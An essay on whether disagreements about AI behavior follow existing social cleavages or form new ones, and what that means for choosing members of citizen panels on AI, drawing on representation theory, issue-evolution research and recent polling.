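# Do Questions About AI Behavior Follow Existing Social Divides or Create New Ones?

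## Why unsettled interests bear on who sits on an AI panel

An AI panel is a group of citizens, users or stakeholders convened to advise on or decide how AI systems should behave. Its members might discuss what a model should refuse to do, how far an employer may use AI to watch its staff, or whether an AI system could matter morally. People disagree about all of these questions, and who should sit on the panel depends partly on whether their disagreements follow existing divides. Some think the groups with a stake in AI have no settled positions on it yet. Others think AI is dividing people along older lines, over labor, privacy, religion and free speech.

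Suppose a panel has to decide whether a companion chatbot, which people use for friendship, emotional support or romance, should say "I love you" to a lonely user who has said it first. A psychologist could tell the panel about dependence, and the developer could tell it what customers ask for, but neither knows first-hand what it is like to be that user. Someone who uses such a chatbot every day might, but daily users may have had quite different experiences. One may find the words a harmless pretence that gets him through the evening, while another may say they are why he stopped calling his sister. If no association of users has worked out a common view, no representative can present one, and the convener has to decide whether including some users on the panel would help.

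Political theorists call someone who shares the background or experiences of the people they represent a descriptive representative. The resemblance need not be visible. In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, Jane Mansbridge (1999) gives the example of a legislator who used to farm and is, to that extent, a descriptive representative of farmers. Similarly, a widower who has spent a year talking to a chatbot could be a descriptive representative of other lonely users, whatever his age or race.

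Most theorists before Mansbridge dismissed the idea that representatives should resemble their constituents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, Hanna Pitkin, whose 1967 book set the terms of the debate, held that constituents should choose representatives for what they do, not what they look like. Some evidence supported Pitkin. Irene Diamond studied New Hampshire in the 1970s, when its legislature had more women than any other state's, and found that most of the women legislators did not see themselves as acting for women. Carol Swain, who studied Black members of Congress, concluded that electing more of them would not necessarily do more for the tangible interests of Black Americans. Mansbridge accepts all of this, so she answers the question in her title with a contingent "yes", meaning that the benefits of resemblance outweigh its drawbacks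 only in some circumstances.

### The four contexts

Mansbridge names four such circumstances, and in *A Contingent 'Yes' Revisited* (2023) she still found them relevant in most cases.

Where one group has long dominated another, the dominant group tends to be inattentive and the subordinate group distrustful, and the two communicate badly. A representative who shares her constituents' experiences can read their signals, and they will tell her more. The benefit varies by group. Claudine Gay found in 1996 that Black constituents were more likely to contact their representative if that person was Black, but Elizabeth Haynes repeated the study for women and found no such effect.

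Mansbridge's main example is Senator Birch Bayh, who in 1970 offered supporters of the Equal Rights Amendment a wording modeled on the Fourteenth Amendment. They rejected it as weaker. They did not much trust Bayh, and they trusted him less after a young male aide reportedly called them hysterical. Mansbridge thinks that a woman senator might have persuaded them to accept the wording and that the states would then very probably have ratified the amendment. The claim about ratification is a guess, but the breakdown in communication did happen.

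Two of the contexts concern standing more than policy. When a society has long treated a group as unfit to rule, seeing its members in office changes what people think it means to belong to that group. Members of a group that doubts the government is its own may also accept decisions more readily when people like them helped make those decisions.

The remaining context matters most for AI. Mansbridge calls interests "uncrystallized", or unsettled, when an issue has three marks:

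- It has not been on the political agenda long.
- Candidates have taken no public position on it.
- Political parties are not organized around it.

After the fall of communism, interests in much of Eastern and Central Europe were unsettled on nearly every issue, and one new Polish party called itself "Party X". More often, a country has settled some issues and not others. Mansbridge thought in 1999 that Americans had largely settled where they stood on economic class, while questions about gender were still emerging and changing fast.

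All three marks concern politicians and the agenda, and none measures what members of a group think. An issue could have all three marks because the group is undecided, or because its members agree completely and no candidate has ever had reason to raise it.

### What a member with the experience adds

When an issue is unsettled, it isn't covered in candidates' platforms, so a voter cannot use them to choose a representative on that issue. She can instead choose someone who is likely to react as she would. An Illinois legislator told Mansbridge in 1981 that he knew what his rural constituents thought of the Equal Rights Amendment without asking them, since "they were brought up the same way that I am". He was consulting his own views and assuming that his constituents shared them.

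On a deliberating body, a member with first-hand experience of an issue notices problems that her colleagues pass over. She can reason from that experience about consequences that nobody has yet written down. She also presses the point harder than a sympathetic outsider would, and with an authority the outsider lacks.

Mansbridge's best-known case has all three. In 1993 Carol Moseley-Braun of Illinois was the only Black member of the US Senate, and she sat on its Judiciary Committee. That spring the committee considered renewing a design patent held by the United Daughters of the Confederacy, a Southern heritage organization, on an insignia that included a Confederate flag. The Senate had routinely renewed the patent every 14 years since 1898, according to *Confederate Flag Ignites Helms' Opposition to Nominee* in the Los Angeles Times. Years later, in the Explorations in Black Leadership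 interview *Jesse Helms, Strom Thurmond & the Confederate Flag*, Moseley-Braun remembered an aide reading through the pending bills and mentioning that one had a Confederate flag attached. She said she objected at once and could not understand why the chairman found the matter complicated. She lobbied the other members one by one, and the committee refused the renewal by 12 votes to 3, according to *Senator Wins Fight Against Insignia* in the Roanoke Times (1993).

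Two months later Senator Jesse Helms of North Carolina revived the patent as an amendment to an unrelated bill. Moseley-Braun hurried to the floor and, by her own account, first made the procedural argument that the committee had already decided the matter. She lost the vote, then changed her argument. "This vote is about race," she told the Senate, in a speech that Time quoted in *Nixing Dixie*. A long debate followed about what the flag meant. Howell Heflin of Alabama, whose grandfather had been a Confederate surgeon and had signed the state's order of secession, said that his forebears might be spinning in their graves and changed his vote. He was one of twenty-seven senators who reversed themselves, and the Senate killed the amendment by 75 votes to 25.

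Mansbridge argues that the usual mechanisms of representation can't explain this. Moseley-Braun had almost certainly never mentioned the patent in her campaign, so she wasn't keeping a promise. Nor did she have to fear that voters would punish her at the next election, because without her the renewal would have gone through unnoticed. Mansbridge attributes her action to a sensibility that came from experience. In the committee round, which Mansbridge leaves out, an aide spotted the flag. Moseley-Braun's contribution was to recognize that it mattered and fight over it twice.

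It is still a single case, and Mansbridge picked it because it succeeded. We can't infer from it how often a lone member notices something and speaks up without effect.

It is also unclear how unsettled the issue was. The patent was new to the agenda, but the flag was already in dispute. The same Time article described a lawsuit by Black Mississippians against their state flag and a failed attempt by Georgia's governor to change his state's flag. Moseley-Braun hardly needed to work out what Black voters would think. The roll call in ProPublica's *Senate Vote 208* is just as mixed, with Democrats voting 54 to 2 to kill the amendment and Republicans splitting 21 to 23. This looks like an old dispute that came up in a routine patent matter, where someone had to recognize it. Mansbridge partly concedes this when she calls race a somewhat more settled issue than gender.

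Mansbridge gives less attention to a cleaner example, the Illinois Commission on the Status of Women. This advisory body was made up of legislators from both parties and a few outsiders, including the antifeminist Phyllis Schlafly. It proposed the bill that made rape within marriage a crime in the state, at a time when neither party had a distinctive position on sexual violence. The commission is much closer to an AI panel than the Senate is. It also shows a limit, because the same bill made the accused prove that the woman had consented. Black women had particular reasons to hesitate over that, given the history of lynching and the unequal conviction rates of Black and white men. One of the commission's 16 members was a Black woman, and Mansbridge could not establish whether the commission ever discussed the matter.

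### Deliberation and vote-counting

Mansbridge separates two jobs that a representative body does. One is to settle conflicts by vote, giving each interest weight in proportion to the number of people who have it. Representatives mostly don't need to resemble their constituents to do this job. A right-handed legislator who will lose his seat for neglecting left-handers will vote as they want.

The other job is deliberation, or working out which policies are good, for whom, and where interests conflict. The threat of losing an election helps little here, because it cannot make legislators think of something they have never had reason to consider. A body choosing a design for surgical instruments should hear from left-handed surgeons because they know things that the others do not.

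This also gives Mansbridge a reply to the most common objection, which is that nobody can say which groups deserve a place. James Morone and Theodore Marmor raised it in 1981 about a law requiring health-planning boards to reflect the local population, asking why redheads or Lithuanians shouldn't be represented. Mansbridge answers that a group belongs in the discussion if and only if its perspective is relevant to the decision. This rule is usable, although people will argue about what is relevant.

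Mansbridge argues that disadvantaged groups usually need more than one speaker per perspective in practice, even though one would be enough in theory. People work out new ideas by talking with others who share the problem. A lone member may hesitate to voice an unpopular view, or may fail to convince colleagues that anyone else holds it. Important work often happens in subcommittees, and one person cannot sit on all of them. Mansbridge's main reason is that members of every group disagree with one another, as the two chatbot users do.

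Anne Phillips drew a related contrast a few years earlier in *The Politics of Presence* (1995). In what she calls a politics of ideas, voters choose between programs, and it hardly matters who voices a view as long as someone does. Phillips argues that this is inadequate for people whom politics has shut out, because their concerns may be missing from every program on offer. She never proposed replacing ideas with presence, and told Hans Asenbaum in *The politics of presence revisited* (2023) that the two "are not exclusive alternatives". She added that representatives do well to speak from experience for people whom others overlook, but that they still answer to the people who elected them for the ideas they stood on.

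### From legislatures to AI panels

Mansbridge wrote mainly about elected legislatures and does not discuss AI, so applying her argument to an AI panel extends it. Some parts carry over better than others.

The argument about deliberation applies well to an AI panel, because a panel that only advises has little to offer except the quality of its thinking. Its members do not face re-election, so they lack the incentive that keeps a right-handed legislator honest about left-handers. Treating such people as representatives also has precedent. The political theorist Mark Warren used the term "citizen representatives" for lay people who stand in for other lay people, as in the British Columbia Citizens' Assembly, whose unelected members assessed the province's electoral system and designed a new one.

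Wendy Salkin, whose 2024 work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, observes that many arguments for descriptive representation suit legislatures better than informal settings. She says an outsider may reasonably speak for a group in some situations, such as when serving would force a member to reveal something that exposes him to serious harm. This closely fits companion chatbots, since a man who regards a chatbot as his partner may not want to say so on a published list of panelists. A convener might do better to interview ten such people in private and have someone those people trust report what they said.

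Mansbridge regards essentialism, the assumption that all members of a group share some essential identity, as the greatest drawback of choosing members by group. This drawback also grows when interests are unsettled. If one woman is put on a panel to give "the women's view" of chatbots that profess love, she has to supply a shared view that women may not have. The remedy implied by Mansbridge's argument is to choose several people for their relevant experience and expect them to disagree.

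### Two views of the public

How much of this applies depends on whether interests in AI are in fact unsettled.

People who think interests in AI behavior are still unsettled can grant that nearly everyone has an opinion about AI, but they claim that these opinions do not yet follow from people's other commitments. A trade unionist, a Baptist and a libertarian each know roughly what their own side thinks about wages, abortion or taxes, but those commitments don't settle whether a machine should say "I love you" to a widower. Two Baptists may well disagree, and either may change their mind after using the machine for a month. Some of the people most affected belong to groups that barely existed a few years ago and have never debated the question among themselves. If that is right, an AI panel is one of the places where these interests will first form, and what they become will depend on who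 is on the panel.

Defenders of the rival view reply that a new object seldom raises a new question. Whether software may time a warehouse worker's breaks is a question about the power of employers. Whether a model should refuse to write an offensive joke is a question about speech, and whether a machine could have moral standing touches on religious beliefs about the soul. Each question involves a social cleavage, meaning a lasting division with a base in social structure, a shared identity on each side and organizations that act for each side. Those organizations have staff, principles and followers who trust them. Most followers will never need to think hard about chatbots because they will adopt the position of their party, church or union. On this account, every old issue was once new, and the three marks describe a stage that it passed through, perhaps quickly. The Confederate flag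 patent, for example, went from routine business to a vote on which Democrats were nearly united within three months.

If the second view is right and a group already knows what it wants on a question, a convener can rely much more on spokespeople. A union official who has never worked in a warehouse can say what warehouse workers want from break-timing software, provided the union has asked them. The hard part is then balancing the known camps fairly. Members of the affected group may still need seats because of distrust, past exclusion or low legitimacy, but the panel does not need them to find out what the group wants. If the first view is right, the workers have not yet formed a position, so the official is guessing, and the panel will record that guess as theirs.

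A convener can also make the opposite mistake by recruiting a few individuals to explore their feelings about a matter that unions have bargained over for decades. This would give chance opinions the weight deserved by a position that thousands of members have already argued through. The right way to choose a panel on break-timing software may not suit a panel on a chatbot that says "I love you".

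## What a social cleavage is and how new issues join old ones

Break-timing software raises a dispute between employers and workers that long predates computers. In the classic account of such social cleavages, published in 1967, Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan traced the parties of Western Europe to conflicts that began long before most Europeans could vote. Nation-building had set churches against governments, and the industrial revolution had set workers against owners. When ordinary people got the vote, Catholics already had parishes and workers had unions, and the mass parties grew out of these communities.

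In 1990, Stefano Bartolini and Peter Mair set out the three parts of a cleavage: a social base, a shared identity and organizations. They argued that these parts strengthen one another over time, according to Hooghe and Marks (2024) in *How Does the Education Cleavage Stack Up Against the Classic Cleavages*. Bartolini (2011), in *Cleavages, social and political*, says cleavages last because people's social position, beliefs and behavior are closely connected. For example, a miner who disagrees with his union about one strike still lives among miners and will probably vote with them next year.

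Most disagreements lack at least one of these parts. People can have a mere difference of opinion, even a sharp one, over whether to keep cats indoors without belonging to different classes or joining any organization. A party gap is the difference between two parties in the share of supporters who give a particular answer in a poll. It can be wide without any social base, because supporters may be repeating a party cue, which is a signal of where their party or its leader stands. They may drop the opinion when the leader does. A passing controversy can draw large protests for a few months, but nothing in people's daily lives keeps it going afterwards.

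### A clear case and a doubtful one

The divide between owners and workers clearly meets the definition of a social cleavage. Whether a person lives on wages or profits shapes most of their life. Workers in the industrial age saw themselves as a class, and they had unions and benefit societies long before there were socialist parties.

It is harder to judge whether education is a social cleavage. Hooghe and Marks argue that the growth of knowledge-based work since the 1960s has divided Western voters by education. Graduates, especially women and people in social and cultural professions, are the core supporters of green and socially liberal parties, while people who stopped at secondary school, especially men in production jobs, are the core supporters of nationalist and traditionalist ones.

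Hooghe and Marks measure this by subtracting a group's share of the electorate from its share of a party's voters. Suppose workers are 60% of voters, and a socialist party wins 40% of workers' votes and 30% of all votes. Workers then supply 80% of the party's votes (0.6 × 0.4 / 0.3), 20 points more than their share of the electorate. By this measure, education now shapes support for the new parties about as strongly as occupation shaped support for the social democratic parties of Norway, Britain and Germany in the 1950s, although the new parties win far fewer votes.

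Education provides a firm social base for a cleavage, since most people finish their schooling young and rarely go back. There are also signs of identity, such as the resentment that some less educated voters feel toward "know-it-alls". But organization is missing, since the new parties had no unions or churches to build on. In response, Hooghe and Marks define a cleavage more narrowly, as the lasting link between social groups and parties.

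That is reasonable for studying elections, but it leaves out what the convener of an AI panel needs most, an organization that can tell her what a group wants. She can ask a union about warehouse workers, but people without degrees have no similar organization.

### What can happen to a new issue

A new issue can relate to existing cleavages in four ways. An old cleavage may absorb it, so that people come to divide over it along an existing line. The issue may cut across the old camps and divide people within each, as abortion did in the US Congress in the early 1970s. More rarely, a change alters the lives of whole groups so deeply that it creates a new cleavage, as industrialization did. Finally, nearly everyone may agree on the issue, as Americans did about vaccinating children against hepatitis B.

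These outcomes can change, as when abortion went from cutting across the parties to dividing them. Some issues never reach an outcome. Carmines and Stimson (1986), in *On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution*, observe that most issues are dormant most of the time and interest only specialists and the people directly affected.

An issue that cuts across the camps can mislead a convener who relies on the established organizations, because each spokesperson will give one answer for members who disagree with each other.

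### Leaders who move first

Carmines and Stimson studied how race came to divide the American parties by comparing roll-call votes on desegregation in Congress from 1945 to 1980 with national election surveys. At the start of that period, the Republicans, still "the party of Lincoln", were more liberal on race than the Democrats. By the end, even southern Democrats were less conservative on race than the Republican party as a whole.

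The difference between the parties on civil rights began to shift first in Congress, after the elections of 1958, and voters took years to notice. When interviewers asked in 1960 which party was more likely to see that Black Americans got fair treatment in jobs and housing, 22.7% said the Democrats, 21.3% said the Republicans and 55.9% saw no difference. A clear difference appeared in the answers only shortly before the 1964 election.

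Voters' feelings toward the parties changed next. Carmines and Stimson compared the quarter of respondents most in favor of desegregation with the quarter most opposed on how warmly they felt toward the two parties in general. The two groups hardly differed in 1956 and 1960, but they did after 1964. Party loyalties changed last and most slowly, largely as new voters replaced old ones.

The process can stall at any of these steps. Voters may never notice that the leaders have changed position, or they may notice and not care. When all the steps occur, the result goes further than absorption in the strict sense, because the parties change along with the issue.

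### Voters who sort themselves

Alan Abramowitz and Kyle Saunders gave voters a larger role in a 1998 article, arguing that the parties drew apart in the Reagan years and that many voters, who could then see the difference, moved to the party that matched what they already believed. Wikisum's *Abramowitz and Saunders*, an unsigned set of graduate students' notes on the article, describes the main test. Among people interviewed in both 1992 and 1994, ideology in 1992 predicted party in 1994 far better than party predicted later ideology.

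Baldassarri and Gelman (2008) also found sorting, but little sign that voters' views had become more consistent across issues. In the national election surveys, the correlation between a person's views on any two issues rose by only about 2 percentage points a decade. The correlation between views on issues and party rose more than twice as fast. They argue that this happened because the parties became more distinct and voters rearranged themselves between them.

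Both accounts hold that leaders have to differ clearly before voters can respond, but they disagree about whether voters already held their opinions. A voter who switches parties to match her opinion has a view of her own, which a party spokesman can fairly report. If she instead adopts her party's opinion of a chatbot, she may give it up after using the chatbot for a month. John Zaller's 1992 book is a standard statement of the view that elites shape public opinion. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller later conceded that he had given too little weight to opinions that elites cannot easily shape, including some that people may be unable to put into words for a pollster.

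### People who judge by cultural outlook

People can also divide over a technology before any politician has mentioned it, because they find it easier to believe that conduct they admire is safe and conduct they dislike is dangerous than the reverse. The legal scholar Dan Kahan calls this cultural cognition. For example, people who admire free enterprise tend to doubt that a new industrial product is harmful, while people who blame industry for inequality tend to suspect that it is.

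*The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) tested this on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. More than 80% of the public had heard little or nothing about it. Pollsters had noticed that most of the few who knew about it liked it, and some expected everyone else to like it too as they learned more.

In December 2006 the researchers surveyed about 1,850 American adults online. They used 30 questions to place each person on two scales, one from hierarchical to egalitarian and the other from individualist to communitarian, meaning more concerned with collective welfare than with individual freedom. About 1,500 people read only a neutral description of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph on its possible benefits, such as stain-resistant clothing and better treatments for disease, and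 another on its possible risks, such as harmful particles and invisible monitoring devices. Everyone then rated the balance of risks and benefits on a four-point scale, with higher scores being more favorable.

| Group | Description only | With balanced information |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
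| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Republicans | 2.66 | 2.74 |
| Democrats | 2.66 | 2.62 |
| White respondents | 2.67 | 2.76 |
| Black respondents | 2.32 | 2.02 |

The information did not change the overall average, but it moved people with different outlooks in opposite directions. Egalitarian communitarians were slightly more favorable than hierarchical individualists without the information and 0.24 points less favorable with it. That difference is small on a four-point scale, but it came from reading two short paragraphs on a subject most of these people had hardly thought about.

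Liberals and conservatives diverged by a statistically significant amount, but Republicans and Democrats did not, so the split followed outlook more clearly than party. The widest gap in the table is between Black and white respondents, and it roughly doubled. Kahan and colleagues point out that race is correlated with cultural outlook, but the group averages can't show whether that correlation explains a gap this large.

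The experiment also suggests why the pollsters went wrong. Of the people who already knew about nanotechnology, 81% thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. But the knowledgeable group was also less worried about mad cow disease, private gun ownership and gay marriage. The same outlook probably made them curious about nanotechnology and relaxed about risk in general, since learning about nanotechnology can't have calmed their fears of mad cow disease.

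A later experiment, reported in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009), varied which fictional experts made the arguments. People tended to side with the expert whose values seemed closest to their own, whichever position that expert took. When they saw experts on both sides who shared their values, people with different outlooks moved closer to agreement. Kahan and Rejeski thought nanotechnology was on course to divide people as nuclear power had, but that this could be avoided.

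### Why some issues sort and others don't

Abortion in the United States took about two decades to become a party issue. Adams (1997), in *Abortion*, examined 176 roll-call votes in Congress between 1973 and 1994. Until 1979, Senate Republicans split over abortion in about the same proportion as House Democrats. By 1994, more than 80% of Democrats in Congress voted for abortion rights, and about the same share of Republicans voted against them.

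Ordinary voters lagged well behind. Until the late 1980s, Republican voters supported abortion rights slightly more than Democratic voters did. Among the Americans most opposed to abortion, Democrats outnumbered Republicans by 35 percentage points in 1972, but by 1992 Republicans outnumbered Democrats by 18 points. National opinion on abortion hardly changed in those years, so Adams infers that many people switched parties and few changed their views on abortion, although no survey followed the same people long enough to prove it.

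Adams concludes that party leaders changed their positions on abortion first and voters followed. If Democrats in Congress had been following their voters, they would have moved against abortion rights. O'Brian (2019), in *Before Reagan*, looks at an earlier period and finds that by 1970 Americans who opposed abortion already tended to be conservative on civil rights, Vietnam and feminism, and by 1972 they leaned toward the Republican candidate for president. Republican leaders were already winning racial conservatives and military hawks, so they had good reason to take the side on abortion that those voters favored.

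Adams's own figures partly support this. In 1972 opponents of abortion backed Nixon by 19 points and supporters of abortion rights backed him by 17, although the pattern reversed again in 1976. The two accounts can be combined. Existing opinion made one side more attractive to the leaders, and after the leaders chose it, voters slowly changed parties to match.

Adams also found that few members of Congress had switched sides, and he thought the parties had changed mainly because new members replaced old ones. But *From Personal to Partisan*, a study of California's state legislators, found that even long-serving members became more partisan on abortion, while their religion predicted their votes less well.

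Genetically modified food never divided Americans into left and right. Kahan cites a large national survey as evidence of this in an answer on the Cultural Cognition Project website. This seems to conflict with the brief he wrote with Rejeski, which lists genetically modified organisms with nuclear power as an example of the same polarizing forces. However, a technology can be fiercely contested without dividing left from right, and Kahan insists elsewhere on the site that few risks ever become sources of cultural conflict.

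Part of the explanation may be that abortion is what political scientists call an "easy" issue. People can form a view of it without expert knowledge, and it stayed on the agenda year after year. The risks of modified crops are more technical. But ease can't be the whole explanation, because climate change and nuclear waste are technical too, and Kahan (2010), in *Fixing the Communications Failures*, points out that they divide Americans along the same lines as abortion and school prayer.

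The vaccines against hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV) make a better comparison because they were so alike. Both viruses spread through sex and cause cancer, and federal health officials recommended vaccinating all children against hepatitis B and all girls aged 11 or 12 against HPV. In the late 1990s, states began requiring the hepatitis B vaccine for school without serious opposition. The HPV vaccine, approved in 2006, set off a national fight.

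Kahan and Landrum (2017), in *A Tale of Two Vaccines—and Their Science Communication Environments*, attribute the difference largely to the manufacturer, Merck. It sought fast-track approval, which at first limited the vaccine to girls and led to headlines about promiscuity. State health boards normally decide, out of public view, which vaccines schools require, but Merck paid for a campaign to have legislatures decide instead. To lobby them, it hired a women's group known for supporting sex education and opposing limits on abortion. It also gave money to the Republican governor of Texas, who issued an order requiring vaccination that the legislature later overturned. Parents who might have first heard about the vaccine from their doctor instead learned of it through a dispute between familiar political opponents.

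The explanation is plausible, and one piece of evidence for it is strong. Groups on the religious right had publicly promised not to oppose the vaccine's approval as long as no legislature made vaccination compulsory. Still, nobody can test what would have happened in 2006 if the company had been more patient. If Kahan and Landrum are right, a new issue is more easily absorbed into an old dispute when the two are closely related, but whether this happens depends on who takes up the issue, and where. The same could hold for AI. A rule about what a chatbot refuses may attract little notice while it is only in a company's internal guidelines, but become a partisan issue within months if a legislature votes on it.

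### AI inside the two American parties

Saunders has since applied his work on sorting to AI (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 18*). In 1960, he writes, the division between the American parties was mainly between labor and capital. By 2024 it was between socially liberal graduates and populist voters without degrees. He argues that AI divides leaders and donors within both parties, cutting across the division between the parties.

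His map for May 2026 has four groups. The Democratic critics of AI include Senator Bernie Sanders, who fears for jobs, and Lina Khan, the former antitrust regulator. The investor Reid Hoffman and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, are on the other side of the party. The Republican critics include Senator Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon, while Vice President JD Vance and the investor Marc Andreessen want AI to advance quickly. Critics in both parties attack the technology companies in similar terms but want different remedies. Khan fought mergers, whereas Hawley wants to change the law on platforms' liability for what users post.

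The economist Arnold Kling objected that few people outside the college-educated core of the Democratic Party care much about AI, and that this core is simply adding it to its existing causes. Saunders largely agreed in his reply in *AIPolitics 19*. He wrote that his map described elites, and that among ordinary voters the existing coalitions are absorbing AI without splitting over it. Voters have not yet formed hardened camps for and against AI as they have over abortion. In the polls he cites from that spring, Democrats already viewed AI much less favorably than Republicans did, but he attributes part of the gap to Democrats' dislike of owners such as Elon Musk and Peter Thiel.

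Saunders names two developments that could change this. The first, which he takes from the political scientist Andy Hall, is a rise in unemployment of about two points that is widely blamed on AI. The second is anger over data centers and electricity bills spreading from places like Festus, Missouri, where voters threw out half the city council over a data center. If either happens and voters still don't sort within one or two election cycles, he says he will have oversold "a donor-class spat".

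The prediction is unusually candid, but the map rests on his own judgment of where prominent people belong, whereas Adams, like Carmines and Stimson, had decades of roll-call votes. He also forecasts that voters will sort by their underlying commitments whichever elites are in charge. That is in tension with his work with Abramowitz, in which voters could sort only once the parties had become clearly different. As long as each party has prominent people on both sides of the issue (Hoffman and Sanders in one, Vance and Hawley in the other), a voter who distrusts AI cannot easily tell which party agrees with her.

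The map also has a single axis, for or against AI, and most of the disputes behind it concern corporate power, jobs and data centers. Senator Marsha Blackburn's child-safety bills come closest to addressing how a chatbot should behave. Hoffman's and Bannon's positions on the industry are weak evidence of whether either would let a chatbot say "I love you" to a widower, or whether they think an AI could matter morally. Disputes over break-timing software could join the old divide over labor while companion chatbots continue to divide people within each party.

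## How to tell a settled group position from a widely shared worry

A group has a settled position only if most of its members hold the same view over time, the view follows from interests they recognize, and some organization states it on their behalf. Half of American adults say that AI's growing use concerns them more than it excites them. That figure shows a shared worry, but it doesn't show what those people want a chatbot to do or whether they would give the same answer later.

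Polls and a few phone calls can help her tell the two apart. She should ask:

- How large is the gap between one group's answers and another's?
- Do the same people answer the same way when a pollster returns?
- Do their answers to related questions fit together?
- Does the result hold up when the wording changes?
- How many people say they don't know?
- Does an organization speak for the group, and has it asked the members?

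### Answers with no attitude behind them

Someone who answers a poll question may have no opinion on it. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse studied American voters who had answered the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two interviews roughly two years apart, compared with 10 in 20 if everyone had tossed a coin. Converse estimated from roll-call votes that 18 in 20 members of Congress would have stayed on the same side.

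Voters' first answers predicted their third answers as well as their second answers did. If the voters had been gradually changing their minds, the first answers should have been worse predictors, because gradual changes add up over time. Converse concluded that on such questions some voters had opinions that never moved and the rest answered at random. For the typical question, this would mean that about 6 people in 20 had an opinion and the other 14 were guessing, 7 of whom took the same side twice by chance.

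This model almost perfectly fitted one question, whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power. Fewer than 20% of voters had a real opinion on it. The model fitted the other questions less well, and Converse thought a small number of people had really changed their minds on those.

Converse tested whether bad wording explained the unstable answers by picking out people who had brought up a subject unprompted elsewhere in their interviews. Their answers on that subject were almost as stable as voters' party loyalties, so the questions worked for people who cared. That doesn't prove that everyone else was guessing, because a question that is clear to someone who follows a subject can confuse someone with a real but half-formed view. Using repeated General Social Survey interviews from 2006 to 2014, Kiley (2021) distinguishes lasting changes of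 attitude from temporary ones, after which people return to a settled baseline, so a person who gives one unusual answer can still have an attitude.

Converse also tested whether people's answers to related questions fitted together. Among candidates for Congress in 1958, the average correlation between answers on domestic issues was 0.53, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Among voters it was 0.23. But voters' answers to two questions about Black Americans, one on school desegregation and one on fair treatment in jobs and housing, had a correlation of 0.57, higher than for any other pair he reports. Most voters had no theory of federal power to connect one policy with another, but they could answer both of these questions from their feelings about a group of people they could picture.

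If the same holds for AI, people will answer more steadily when they can see which familiar group stands to gain or lose. Nearly everyone has feelings about workers or employers, so answers about software that times workers' breaks should be fairly steady. Answers about how cautiously a model should treat chemistry questions should be less steady, because such a rule doesn't visibly help or hurt a familiar group.

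### Three publics with no party gap

A small gap between the parties can arise in quite different ways, though journalists often report it as agreement. Imagine three countries, each with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, where a pollster asks whether a chatbot should ever tell a user that it loves them. In the first, nine in ten people in each party say no. In the second, each party splits evenly, because regular churchgoers mostly say no and everyone else mostly says yes. In the third, nobody has thought about the question, so everyone picks yes or no at random.

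| | Accord | Divide | Shrug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats who say no | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Republicans who say no | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Party gap | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points |
| Gap between churchgoers and others | 0 points | 80 points | 0 points |
| People who give the same answer six months later | 95% | 95% | 50% |

The totals are enough to identify Accord, but a pollster cannot tell Divide from Shrug with a single poll that records only party. The pollster also has to ask about churchgoing or poll the same people again.

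A convener should choose her panel differently in each of the three countries. In Accord she can choose almost anyone. In Divide she needs both churchgoers and others, and she could reasonably ask churches to nominate some of the panelists. In Shrug people have no opinions to represent yet, so she would do better to find people who have used such chatbots and give them time to think.

### How much a party gap explains

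The raw gap between parties gives little sense of how much people disagree within each one. To see that, it helps to calculate what share of the total variation in answers lies between the parties.

Score each "yes" as 1 and every other answer as 0. Suppose two groups are equal in size, shares p1 and p2 of them say yes, and p is the mean of those shares. The total variance is then p(1 − p). Each group's share lies (p1 − p2)/2 away from the mean, so the variance between the groups is (p1 − p2)²/4. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives:

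**share of variance explained = (p1 − p2)² / [4p(1 − p)]**

The result is 0 when both groups answer alike and 1 when everyone in one group says yes and nobody in the other does. Because the formula squares the gap, a small gap gives a result close to 0.

*Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports two surveys by the nonpartisan Pew Research Center. In June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. In March, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. For trust, the gap is 0.18 and the mean is 0.45, so party explains 0.18² / (4 × 0.45 × 0.55), or about 3% of the variance.

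*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports a third survey, which asked about politicians by name. The research company SSRS interviewed 1,330 adult citizens for the center in February and March 2026. Asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better or worse job than Donald Trump of regulating AI, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said better.

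| Survey | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% | 0.01% |
| Pew, March 2025 | Trust the US to regulate AI | 36% | 54% | 3% |
| Annenberg, early 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 6% |
| Annenberg, early 2026 | Harris would regulate AI better than Trump | 73% | 8% | 44% |

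If you guessed that a stranger would answer "doesn't trust" to Pew's question about trust, you would be right 55% of the time, and knowing the stranger's party would raise that only to 59%. On the Harris question, knowing the party would raise your accuracy from about 60% to more than 80%.

A gap that explains 3% of the variance can still matter in a close election. But a convener who picks one Democrat to give "the Democratic view" on trust in regulation will often pick someone who disagrees with most other Democrats. The formula also leaves out independents, but few people are excluded because both organizations count those who lean toward a party as its supporters.

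Democrats and Republicans are about equally worried about AI's risk to society. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025, found that 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans rated that risk in the two highest categories. Party explained 0.03% of the variance in ratings.

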